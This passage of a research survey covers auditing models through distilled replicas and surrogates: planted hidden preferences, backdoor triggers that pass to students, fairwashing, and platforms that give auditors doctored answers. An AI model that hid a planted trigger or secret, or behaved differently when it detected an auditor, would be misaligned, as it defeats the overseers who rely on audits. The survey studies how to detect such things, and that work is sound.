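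They have narrowed their proposal as a result. They originally imagined distilling a suspect model into a weaker, unrelated one, but now suggest distilling it into its own checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. This preserves the shared base, but the replica is no smaller than the original, and the checkpoint might already be capable enough to evade an audit.

### Distill to Detect

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) try to expose a hidden preference by making the student too limited to copy everything. They planted a preference for owls, or for the soft drink Fanta, in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by training it to match the outputs of a copy instructed to favour one or the other. They stopped training while the preference still appeared only in answers to relevant questions, such as which animal the model likes best.

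The auditor needs the suspect model and the original model its developer started from. The auditor attaches a "cartridge" to the original. The cartridge is a short list of learned keys and values that attention handles as if they came from text before the prompt. Training changes only the cartridge, to bring the original's output probabilities as close as possible to the suspect's on 5,000 unrelated requests. The main version of the cartridge takes up the space of 16 tokens.

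To explain why this should work, Talaei and colleagues split the difference between the suspect's logits and the original's into two parts:

Δ = Δ(bias) + Δ(rest)

The bias raises the logits of the same few tokens on every prompt. The other changes are small and scattered, and they can cancel the bias on unrelated prompts. For example, if the bias raises the logit for "owl" by 2 in an answer about gardening and the other changes lower it by 2, the suspect looks normal. A cartridge with room only for the most consistent change would learn the increase but not the cancellation, so the original with its cartridge would start to mention owls. A larger student would learn both and look as normal as the suspect.

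Measurements on the owl model support this account. The eight strongest components of the change contained 86% of the owl signal but only 51% of the total change.

Talaei and colleagues then had two AI auditors search for the preference without being told its topic. The auditors were the AuditBench agent and Petri, which tests a model in many scenarios. The researchers compared the cartridge with a full-size student and with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the model's weights. The table shows how often each auditor found the preference.

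| Model audited | Owl, Petri | Owl, AuditBench agent | Fanta, Petri | Fanta, AuditBench agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 37% | 13% | 33% | 17% |
| Original with cartridge | 70% | 30% | 100% | 67% |
| Original with LoRA | 10% | 6% | 47% | 20% |
| Full-size student | 17% | 11% | 47% | 40% |

The full-size student learned the Fanta preference, which appeared in 74% of its answers to questions about drinks. It also learned not to mention Fanta elsewhere, so Petri found the preference less than half the time.

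After the suspect was trained further on mathematics, the cartridge still worked, and Petri found the owl preference in 28 of 30 audits. The gains were smaller with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, where Petri's success rate rose from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta.

Limited capacity can't be the whole explanation. Among cartridges of 4 to 64 tokens, the one with 16 brought out the preference most strongly, as the theory predicts. But when Talaei and colleagues tried LoRA at many sizes, down to the smallest possible, Petri never found the Fanta preference more than 47% of the time. They attribute the difference to having planted the preference through instructions in a prompt. Such instructions influence later text through keys and values, and a cartridge also consists of keys and values. They caution that the method may work less well on biases planted by other means,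 such as poisoned training data.

The cartridge can make a secret easier to notice. Although it is small, it runs on top of the complete original model, so it doesn't reduce the compute needed to question that model.

### No trial yet with matched hidden states

Every student audited in these trials learned from outputs alone. No published trial appears to have planted a secret in a teacher, trained a student to match the teacher's hidden states, and then audited the student.

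Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* excludes methods that copy the teacher's internals because they would lose many of the safety benefits of distillation. Its main goal is a student that has the teacher's abilities but not its bad tendencies, and this could fail if the student ends up with a similar internal structure. An auditor wants the student to keep the bad tendencies, so a similar structure could help.

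Hidden-state matching may transfer more of a secret, since more detailed training signals have already done so. Prasanna and colleagues' students confessed more often when trained on probabilities than on text alone. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher's numerical skill transferred through unrelated word lists only when the student matched the teacher's probabilities. Hidden states are more detailed still, and matching them might partly make up for a small student starting from different weights than its teacher. But the student might also learn to deny the secret sooner, and then it would be no easier to audit than its teacher.

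Researchers could test this by repeating the 8B experiment with a projector and a hidden-state term in the loss. The AuditBench teachers are public, and the small students trained on outputs alone provide a baseline of 18%.

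## Audits of deployed decision systems through surrogate models

The researchers who planted secrets in language models owned the teachers and could train students on them freely, but an outsider who wants to examine a credit-scoring system usually has only its scores. The oldest practical way to audit by distillation suits this situation, because the auditor fits a surrogate, a simple and readable model, to the system's answers and then studies the surrogate. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (Biehler, Guermazi and Starck, 2022) describes a forerunner from 1996, in which Breiman and Shang trained a single decision tree on the answers of an ensemble. Since the auditor never sees the system's hidden states, these audits show how much matching outputs alone can achieve.

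### Distill-and-Compare

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, assumed that the auditor can't even put questions to the system. The auditor has only a table of past cases, with the score each person received, what happened to that person later, and some of the person's features. Tan and colleagues fit two models to this table. One, the mimic, predicts the score, and the other predicts the real outcome. Both have the same additive form:

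prediction = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each curve hᵢ gives the contribution of feature i, such as age, and each hᵢⱼ gives the extra contribution of a pair of features. Because the contributions are summed, the auditor can subtract one model's curve from the other's. If the mimic's age curve is higher at 25 than the outcome model's, the system seems to overestimate the risk of 25-year-olds. Both models must use the same scale, so Tan and colleagues first transform any score that doesn't rise linearly with the log-odds of the outcome.

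They tried the method on four systems, two of which had known contents. One was a published formula for judging whether a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives 3, 1 and 1 points for three circumstances, and the mimic recovered those numbers. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The mimic gave weight to the eight features that the police said they used and none to eight others, including race and sex. (This means only that race adds nothing once the other features are known. Average scores can still differ by race.)

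The remaining two systems were the loan ratings of Lending Club, an online lender, and COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. The COMPAS mimic rated African Americans as riskier, and white people as less risky, than the recorded outcomes justified. Tan and colleagues caution that those outcomes may reflect discrimination.

The COMPAS mimic was also a poor copy. Its typical error was about 2 points on a ten-point scale, and a random forest, which is more flexible but less readable, did no better. Tan and colleagues suspected that their data lacked a feature COMPAS uses. If that feature also predicts reoffending, the errors of the mimic and the outcome model should be correlated. The correlation was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other systems. Part of the racial difference could therefore come from a missing feature that varies with race.

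Biehler and colleagues, at the French bank BPCE, mention the objection that an imperfect copy casts doubt on explanations drawn from it. They avoid this problem by training decision trees on a neural network's answers in order to use the trees in its place, so an auditor can read the model that makes the decisions.

### A blinded test with planted flaws

As in the language-model trials, Liu and Yang (2026) planted flaws in their own models for *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained eight models to predict death or dependency after a stroke from 25 facts about each patient, then made three flawed copies of each model. Some copies underestimate the risk for a subgroup by 1.0 in log-odds, which turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%. Others reverse the effect of a known risk factor, or make the predicted risk jump at an arbitrary age, blood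 pressure or delay before treatment.

GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each of the 32 models three times. It could query the models but not inspect their internals. In each audit, it wrote a list of problems and a surrogate that was a sum of simple terms. For comparison, an analyst fitted a shorter surrogate to each model. The table shows the average distance, in log-odds, between the surrogates' predictions and the audited models'.

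| Audited models | Language model's surrogates | Analyst's surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.085 | 0.155 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.141 | 0.209 |
| Neural network | 0.269 | 0.302 |
| All 32 | 0.126 | 0.186 |

For a patient with a 50% risk, an error of 0.126 is about 3 percentage points and an error of 0.186 is just under 5. The language model's surrogates were closer but harder to read, with a median of 128 terms, compared to 42 for the analyst's.

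GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It failed on only one of the 24 flawed models, the one with the weakest of the reversed risk factors, and missed that flaw in every run. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. They didn't test whether the analyst's surrogates revealed any flaws. It is also unclear how much GPT-6 Astra's own surrogates helped, because it produced them together with its lists of problems. Its task was easier than a real audit, since the prompt listed the three kinds of problem to look for.

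False alarms were common. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance. Most of the failures described real features of the model that were too small to count, but 15% of the 1,089 described something they couldn't find in the model. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw. In flawed models, though, it usually listed the real flaw first.

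In all three runs, GPT-6 Astra found a flaw that affected few patients. Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of being unconscious in one model, which changed the predictions for only 1% of patients, but by 3.85 on average. Missing this flaw would raise a surrogate's average error by only about 0.04. GPT-6 Astra could find it because "unconscious" was one of 25 listed inputs, each of which it could switch on at will. An auditor of a language model has no such list of possible triggers.

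### Surrogates that choose the questions

An auditor can also use surrogates without interpreting them. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the disparity in how well a system ranks texts for two social groups. This disparity is the difference between the two groups' AUCs, where AUC is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen positive example, such as a hateful comment, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

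The auditor first queries the system on a few texts, then trains two surrogates, one to maximize the disparity and the other to minimize it. Both must reproduce every score received so far to within 0.01. The estimate is the midpoint between their two disparities. The auditor then queries the 16 texts on which the surrogates' scores differ most, retrains both, and repeats. Each new score rules out some surrogates that fit the earlier scores, so the range narrows.

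Hartmann and colleagues tested this on a hate-speech classifier in which they had planted a disparity of about 0.14. The average error fell below 0.02 after 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across the groups. They also audited GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial language model, on inferring people's occupations from short biographies. Reaching the same error there took 340 queries, compared with 1,748 for balanced random sampling.

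The surrogate's size made little difference. With surrogates of 66, 110 and 125 million parameters, the error after 500 queries was between 0.013 and 0.017, and the smallest surrogate needed the fewest queries to get below 0.02. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that a surrogate doesn't have to share the system's internal representations to pick informative queries. The size comparison is weak evidence for this, because it used three runs per surrogate and all three surrogates were closely related to BERT. The savings on GPT-4.1-mini are better evidence, since that model is much larger than BERT and has a different design.

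The surrogate's likeness to the audited system may matter more for knowing how far to trust the result. The hate-speech classifier was itself a version of BERT, and the range between the two surrogates contained its true disparity at least 95% of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini, it did so only 33% to 37% of the time, which Hartmann and colleagues attribute to the mismatch between surrogate and system.

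They also trained an ordinary surrogate only to imitate the hate-speech classifier. Its scores were close to the classifier's after a few hundred queries, but its disparity became a reliable estimate of the classifier's only after 500 to 750. Before that, it often got the direction of the disparity right but the size badly wrong. Close agreement on individual scores was therefore not enough to reproduce the disparity being audited.

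### Fairwashing

In all these audits, the auditor built the surrogate. If a regulator instead asks a company to explain its system, the company may supply the surrogate and has a reason to choose a flattering one. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed how a company could find a surrogate that agrees closely with an unfair system but looks much fairer.

A small example shows why this is easy. Suppose a lender's system decides on loans for 100 men and 100 women. The lender gives the auditor a surrogate that rejects 10 of the men the system approved and approves 10 of the women it rejected.

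| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 60 | 40 | 20 points |
| Surrogate | 50 | 50 | 0 points |

The surrogate agrees with the system on 180 of 200 people, or 90%, yet shows no gap between the two groups. When the groups are the same size, changing only g/2 of the decisions is enough to hide a gap of g.

The 2019 method searches through short lists of if-then rules for those with the lowest value of

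(1 − β) · disagreement + β · unfairness + λ · number of rules

where unfairness is the gap in positive decisions between two groups, and a larger β puts more weight on looking fair. For a system that predicts incomes from census data, the gap between men and women was 0.13. The best rule list had a gap of 0.058 and agreed with the system on 90.8% of people. On data about reoffending, the method cut the racial gap from 0.17 to 0.080, with 74.8% agreement.

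In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) extended the test to four datasets, four measures of unfairness and several kinds of system. They fitted logistic regressions with less than half the system's unfairness. These still agreed with the system above 92% of the time for census incomes, 96% for a bank's marketing campaign, 90% for credit card defaults and 81% for reoffending. Surrogates fitted without that limit on unfairness agreed only slightly more often.

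Testing the surrogate on people the company hadn't used to build it would probably not expose the trick, because agreement and apparent fairness were about the same on new people. The surrogates also fitted other models: one that agreed with a neural network on 95% of people agreed with three different kinds of model on 93% to 95%. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring how much unfairness varies among all surrogates with similarly high agreement, since a wide range would let the company choose one that looks fair.

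Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, compare how the surrogate disagrees with the system in each group. In the loan example, the surrogate rejects 17% of the men the system approved but none of the approved women. It also approves 17% of the women the system rejected but none of the rejected men. An honest surrogate usually makes similar mistakes in both groups. Their detector compares the two groups' error rates using KL divergence and raises an alarm when the divergence passes a threshold.

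A company that knows about the detector can search for the fairest-looking surrogate that stays below the detection threshold. For one COMPAS system with a gap of 21.4 percentage points, a threshold of 0.2 let the company present a surrogate with no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could present was 10.7 points, half the actual gap.

Even an honest surrogate makes an unfair system look somewhat fairer. Suppose the surrogate approves a share T of the people the system approves and a share F of those it rejects, and these shares are the same in both groups. Then

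surrogate's gap = (T − F) · system's gap

With T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, a gap of 20 points shrinks to 16 even if nobody cheats. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that auditors can't completely eliminate fairwashing as long as the system itself is unfair.

A developer could likewise train a replica of a language model to match the teacher on all inputs except those that reveal a known flaw, and measured agreement would hardly fall. It is therefore safer for the auditor to distill the replica.

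### Doctored answers and later changes

An auditor who builds the surrogate still depends on the platform to answer honestly. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits*, point out that a platform can recognise an auditor who uses its official interface and give that auditor law-abiding answers. A surrogate fitted to those answers would reproduce the false compliance. The paper proposes that auditors also collect data covertly, as ordinary users, and compare it with the answers from the official interface.

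Checking a system's official answers against covertly collected data creates a dilemma, which has been proved in a simple form. If the auditor can check every official answer this way, the covert data would have been enough for the audit. If the audit needs information that only the official interface provides, the auditor can't fully check that information and has to trust it. Partial checks fall between these two cases and are sometimes enough to reach a verdict.

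A company can also answer honestly and change its system after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness it could add without contradicting any answer it gave. Let B be the number of people whose decisions the auditor checked and s the size of the larger group. Let N be the number of decisions the company would want to flip, which are the rejections in the favoured group and the approvals in the other. The company can then widen the gap by at least

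(N − B) / s

whenever N is larger than B. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people and the system approves half of each, so the gap is zero and N is 1,000. If the auditor checks 200 decisions, the company can still create a gap of 80 percentage points. This assumes that the company knows which decisions the auditor checked and can change any of the others freely. In tests with logistic regressions and neural networks, which are less flexible, the gap grew by less than the formula gives.

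### What an auditor with the weights can prove

An auditor with access to the weights can detect later changes, provided they can confirm that the company is running the same weights. Access to the weights doesn't necessarily produce a better surrogate. When Liu and Yang let GPT-6 Astra read the weights of two of their neural networks, its surrogates explained 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, compared with 94.7% from queries alone.

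An auditor who has the weights of both an original network and a compressed copy can try to prove that the two networks' outputs differ by no more than a stated amount on every input in a chosen range. The surrogate audits above cannot give this guarantee, because they measure agreement only on samples.

One way to construct the proof is to track the difference between the two networks layer by layer. Suppose a neuron in the original multiplies its input by 2.03, the compressed copy rounds this weight to 2, and the input lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting one weight from the other shows that the outputs differ by 0.03 times the input, so by at most 0.03. Calculating each neuron's range separately gives 0 to 2.03 and 0 to 2, which would allow a difference of up to 2.03.

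The calculation becomes less precise when a neuron might be active in one network and inactive in the other, because the proof must cover the worst case. Splitting the input range into smaller pieces restores some precision, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The method also works best when the copy keeps the original's layout, as it does after rounding, because a student with fewer and narrower layers has no matching neurons to subtract.

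These limits restrict the method to small networks. ACAS Xu, a common test case for neural network verification, is a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 parameters. The smaller student of Guigon and colleagues has about 9,000 times as many parameters as one of these networks. No published proof of this kind appears to cover a language model and its distilled student.

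## Tests on rare inputs, unfamiliar inputs and hidden triggers

No method can yet prove that a language model and its student agree on every input, so researchers measure agreement on inputs they can collect. Agreement was poor in early tests on image classifiers, even when conditions strongly favored the student.

### How often students agree with their teachers

In an easy first case, Stanton and colleagues trained a small teacher network on only 200 handwritten digits, then distilled it into a student network of the same design using 60,000 digits and up to 700,000 other handwritten characters. With enough images, the two gave the same answer on more than 99% of test digits. The teacher was right only about 85% of the time, so the student had copied nearly all of its mistakes, which is what an auditor would want.

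Larger networks did much worse. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 56-layer student agreed with an identical 56-layer teacher on less than 80% of test images, even with 50,000 artificial images added to the training data. Lack of capacity can't explain this, because the student could have held an exact copy of the teacher's weights. When the teacher was an ensemble of five such networks, agreement reached at most 86%. Students of an unrelated teacher often agreed with the ensemble nearly as much, so most of that agreement probably came from general competence.

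The students didn't fully match the teacher on their own training images either. Agreement was 95% with the 50,000 artificial images included, and as low as 60% when the training photographs were heavily altered. Longer training helped only a little, raising a 20-layer student's agreement from 79% after 300 passes through the data to 83% after 5,000.

Starting the student near the teacher's weights helped far more. Stanton and colleagues started it from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's trained weights, which isn't possible when the student is narrower than the teacher. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, training settled on a different solution, and the student and teacher often disagreed. When the share was 37.5% or more, agreement was nearly 100%.

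In another test, the student started from the same random weights as the teacher. Its internal states were slightly more like the teacher's (CKA in the middle of the network was 0.937, compared with 0.925 for students with their own random start), but agreement was 77% in both cases.

Later studies tested whether students that benefit more from distillation also agree more with their teachers. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) trained students on only part of the teacher's training data. Students trained on a tenth of CIFAR-100 reached 61% accuracy when they learned from the teacher's outputs and 35% when they learned from labels. When distillation raised accuracy more, it also tended to raise agreement with the teacher more, although agreement never reached 100%.

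Compared with training on labels, output matching made image students' hidden states more like the teacher's, but often made language students' hidden states less like the teacher's. A developer therefore can't rely on output matching to give a language replica the same hidden states as its teacher.

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found no such link between accuracy and agreement in language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Some small students agreed with a 14-billion-parameter teacher on up to 94.5% of simple arithmetic problems. But agreement had no statistically significant correlation with student performance on four of six arithmetic tests, and the correlation was negative on the other two (−0.63 and −0.37). They seem to use "performance" to mean the gain from distillation, since they report that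 performance falls as students get larger.

Ramesh and colleagues also measured how closely the students' written reasoning resembled the teacher's, and found almost no correlation with performance either. But the measure compares the models' wording, and two models can write similar explanations while computing their answers differently.

The two studies varied different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Lanzillotta and colleagues varied the amount of data and measured agreement between networks of the same design, while Ramesh and colleagues used students of several sizes and several distillation methods.

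Distillation does pass on some mistakes. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) tested 30 pairs of networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. Distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in every pair and cut the KL divergence by more than half on average. On some jets, students trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, and distillation pulled students towards the teacher's errors. A transformer with only a thousand parameters was too small for distillation to bring it closer to its teacher.

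### Where the disagreements fall

A replica that agrees with its teacher on 95% of inputs is more useful if the disagreements are random than if they are concentrated on the unusual inputs an auditor cares about. The best-known evidence comes from pruning rather than distillation. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) removed up to 90% of the weights of image classifiers during training. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and flagged every test image on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of 30 unpruned networks. They also counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the overall accuracy. The table shows results for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs.

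| Change to the networks | Accuracy | Flagged images, out of 50,000 | Classes affected, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.5% | 1,819 | 68 |
| 50% of weights removed | 75.9% | 2,193 | 170 |
| 90% of weights removed | 72.6% | 5,136 | 637 |
| Weights rounded to 16 bits | 76.7% | 2,019 | 58 |

Rounding weights to 16 bits (the last row) barely changes a network, so most of the 2,019 images flagged there are probably ones on which any two groups of 30 networks would differ. About 50 of the 1,000 classes would also pass the significance test by chance. The results for light pruning are therefore hard to tell from noise, but removing 90% of the weights had a much larger effect than chance could explain.

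The flagged images were difficult even for unpruned networks, which classified about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 images. About 44% of the flagged images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning damages performance on less frequent cases. Part of the pattern is unavoidable, however, because the networks' most common answer changes most easily on images where they already disagreed.

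The best comparison for distilled language models is in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, by Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021). They trained BERT and several six-layer models on the same tasks, then tested them on ordinary examples and on unfamiliar ones designed so that shortcuts give wrong answers. For instance, a model might classify one sentence as following from another if both contain the same words. It would then wrongly classify "the lawyer thanked the doctor" as following from "the doctor thanked the lawyer". The table gives accuracy in percent.

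| Model | Inference, ordinary | Inference, unfamiliar | Fact checking, ordinary | Fact checking, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 12 layers | 84.2 | 59.8 | 86.2 | 58.9 |
| DistilBERT | 82.3 | 51.2 | 84.5 | 51.9 |
| MiniLM | 83.1 | 51.4 | 84.2 | 53.4 |
| BERT's first six layers, no distillation | 80.8 | 51.6 | 84.4 | 52.6 |
| Six layers trained from scratch, no distillation | 81.6 | 52.2 | 85.8 | 54.7 |

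On the inference task, DistilBERT was 1.9 points behind BERT on ordinary examples and 8.6 points behind on unfamiliar ones, where it did little better than guessing. But on a third task, recognising duplicate questions, DistilBERT was at most one point behind on every test set.

Du and colleagues attribute part of the loss to distillation, but the six-layer models that had no teacher did about as badly, so small size is the more likely cause. Both students had learned partly from their teacher's internals, but this didn't preserve BERT's advantage on unfamiliar examples. However, every model was then trained further on labels for each task, which could have weakened any likeness to the teacher that distillation had produced.

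Du and colleagues also examined which ordinary examples lose the most accuracy, but only in pruned versions of BERT. The accuracy gap between examples that a model can solve using shortcuts and harder ones was 16.1 points with 40% of the weights removed and 22.7 points with 85% removed.

A more direct question for an auditor is whether two models make the same mistakes. In *Compressed models are NOT miniature versions of large models*, Rai, Pal and Awekar (2024) compared BERT-large with five smaller models from the same family. They trained all six to answer questions about a passage. To compare two models, they divided the number of questions both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. A score of 1 means the two models got the same questions wrong.

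The score between BERT-large and the smaller models ranged from 0.53 for BERT-base, the largest of the five, down to 0.22 for the smallest. Some decline is inevitable because weaker models make more errors. If the large model makes 20 errors and a small one makes the same 20 plus 40 more, the score is only 0.33. But none of the smaller models reproduced all of BERT-large's errors, so an auditor who studied one of them instead would have missed some of BERT-large's faults.

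BERT-base is a better comparison than BERT-large for judging distillation, because it was DistilBERT's teacher. The overlap between DistilBERT's errors and BERT-base's was 0.49, lower than the 0.57 between DistilBERT and BERT-medium, another small model. In this test, similar size seems to have mattered at least as much as the teacher-student relationship.

Rai and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations by finding the ten passages that each model represented most similarly to a given one. BERT-base and DistilBERT shared about six of the ten on average before they were trained to answer questions, and fewer than two afterwards. The same happened to every other pair, so training two models separately on a new task can remove most of this similarity. An auditor who wants a replica of a finished model should therefore distil it after all its other training.

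*DiffGate* (2026) suggests that an auditor with access to both student and teacher wouldn't find faults reliably by looking for the tokens on which the two disagree most. It compared a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher on the student's own solutions. In mathematics, average disagreement was almost the same for correct and incorrect solutions. In programming, it was somewhat higher for incorrect ones (0.551 against 0.478 per token), but still a weak guide. The largest disagreements often fell on ordinary words or variable names rather than on the step where the reasoning went wrong.

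### Simplified models that mislead on new inputs

The closest test of whether internal similarity carries over to new inputs used simplified models instead of distilled students. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) took trained transformers and simplified one part of each, leaving every other weight unchanged. The simplified models were therefore much closer to the originals than any compact student is to its teacher.

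Their main experiment used two-layer models that had learned to close brackets. After "( [ ] {", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "}". The training texts contained 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models' first layer appears to compute how deeply nested each position is. The second layer then uses its queries and keys to find the most recent open bracket at the right depth.

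Friedman and colleagues recorded the second layer's queries and keys on 1,000 training texts, found the directions in which they varied most, and made the model compute attention from those directions alone. With four directions, the simplified model gave the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on new texts whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often gave a different answer.

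Deeper nesting caused similar problems. On texts nested more deeply than any in training, the original was correct about 75% of the time. A version with eight directions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original had succeeded.

The strongest directions record coarse facts, such as whether the bracket depth is odd or even. A model that had only this fact would confuse depth 3 with depth 5, and attention to a bracket two levels too high or too low was a common error. The original model also relies on finer distinctions, which account for little of the variation on training texts but matter on new ones. Training a narrow student with squared error likewise favors keeping the strong directions and dropping the weak ones.

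An auditor who studied the version with fewer directions would find failures that the original doesn't have, but another simplification led to the opposite error. The original spreads its attention over several brackets, and Friedman and colleagues replaced this with a rule that puts all of it on the highest-scoring one. The new model was faithful to the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. An auditor who studied it would underestimate how often the original fails on deeper nesting.

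The results were similar for four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. When Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time, the predictions changed more often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest effect came from a head that seems to copy names from earlier in the code. Simplifying it left 75% of the model's correct predictions of repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. The predictions did not change more often on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

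This test is harsher than distillation in that the models had no chance to adapt after losing information. A student can learn to compensate, but only on the inputs it trains on, and Han's retrained students stopped resembling their teachers on kinds of text left out of the retraining. The test is also gentler in that it altered only one component of the original. The models were small, so the gaps may differ in size in large models. But the experiments show that a model can closely match the original on familiar inputs and still fail to match it on unfamiliar ones, even when it is made mostly of the original's own parts.

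### Whether triggers pass to the student

Triggers are the hardest case, because the distillation data may contain no example of the behaviour. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, using teachers from the Qwen and Gemma families. They planted four triggers, one per teacher. Each trigger made its teacher refuse any request. The students were either the same size as the teacher or about a third to a half as large.

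Some students were trained on text the teacher generated, and others were trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position. The prompts were either 3,000 everyday questions or requests for number sequences. None of the training examples showed the teacher responding to its trigger. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that each kind of model refused, averaged over four students.

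| Model | All four triggers | Trigger that transferred best |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Students before distillation | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Trained on text, number sequences | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Trained on text, everyday questions | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Trained on probabilities, number sequences | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| Trained on probabilities, everyday questions | 31.0% | 57.5% |

Students trained on text refused no more often than before distillation, so essentially nothing transferred. Matching probabilities on everyday questions transferred much more, up to 85.5% for one student and trigger. The average was 57.5% for the trigger that transferred best and 31.0% across all four triggers. Mansurov and colleagues trained most of these students only once, so individual figures could change if the training were repeated.

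A replica's size matters. When trained on their teachers' probabilities for everyday questions, students as large as their teachers refused 41% of triggered prompts on average, while smaller students refused 21%. Size may not fully explain this difference, because the smaller students also started from different weights than their teachers, which weakens transfer in subliminal learning.

The teachers had learned one fixed refusal sentence, but even the students that had inherited the behaviour never gave that sentence word for word. They worded their refusals differently, and Mansurov and colleagues detected these only by having another language model judge the answers. An auditor who found a suspicious phrase in the teacher and searched for it in the student would have found no match.

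### Why rare behaviour leaves so little signal

A teacher with a hidden trigger behaves almost normally when the trigger is absent, so the text it writes is nearly the same as an unmodified model's and gives a student little unusual behavior to learn from. The loss is also averaged over ordinary inputs, so an error on an input that almost never occurs barely changes it.

Probabilities can reveal changes too small to appear in sampled text. Suppose that planting the trigger raises the chance of a refusal on ordinary prompts from 0.01% to 0.1%. The expected number of refusals in 3,000 sampled answers then rises from 0.3 to 3, which is too few for a student trained on those answers to learn much from. For a student trained to match probabilities, however, the tenfold increase is part of the training target on all 3,000 prompts.

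On ordinary prompts without the trigger, the teachers still gave the tokens of the planted sentence an average probability of 61% in one family and 76% in the other. These are geometric means, with each token's probability conditioned on the earlier part of the sentence. This could help explain how students learn to refuse, but it doesn't explain how they learn to do so mainly when the trigger is present. Mansurov and colleagues don't identify the mechanism.

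Knowledge that affects many of a teacher's answers passes to students more easily. Mansurov and colleagues trained other teachers on questions from GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice science test, and distilled them in the same four ways. Training on the teacher's answers to everyday questions raised the students' average GPQA score from 26.3% to 31.1%, although those answers had nothing to do with the test. The smallest student's score didn't improve when the answers to the same questions came from a teacher that hadn't been trained on GPQA. Training on text alone was enough to transfer these modest gains, but not the triggers.

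This is a problem for an auditor, who could find a broad change in the teacher fairly easily but needs help to find a rare one. The replica is most likely to lack the behaviours that the audit is meant to uncover. Attackers can also design triggers to survive distillation, so a developer can't rely on distillation to remove them.

### Triggers under hidden-state matching

Most evidence about triggers and hidden-state matching comes from researchers who want to keep triggers out of students. In *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) considered a developer who downloads an image classifier without knowing that it contains a trigger, then distils it by matching hidden states. They tested three types of trigger in 12 combinations of dataset, teacher and student.

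Two of the three trigger types were designed to persist when someone trains a new model from the old one, and they still worked on 50% to 96% of triggered images in the students. The third worked on only 6% to 24%. In one pair, the student had 12% of the teacher's parameters. Its accuracy on ordinary images was between 78.5% and 80.2% whichever trigger the teacher had, but the triggers worked on 96%, 75% and 22% of triggered images. Accuracy on ordinary images was therefore almost no help in telling whether the trigger had survived.

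These results show that hidden-state matching can transfer a trigger to a much smaller network, but can also lose most of the trigger's effect. They don't show whether it transfers more of that effect than output matching does, because all these students matched hidden states. The networks were image classifiers, and triggers may behave differently in language models.

Chen and colleagues also found that hidden states varied more in networks with triggers than in clean ones. Their defence adjusts the teacher's hidden states to reduce this variation before the student learns to match them, and it cut the triggers' success rate by 85% on average. This helps a developer who wants a safe student, but an auditor would have to avoid it because it removes evidence that the replica is supposed to preserve. The extra variation might be more useful as a warning sign in the teacher itself, where an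 auditor could measure it without training a student.

### Suppressed abilities

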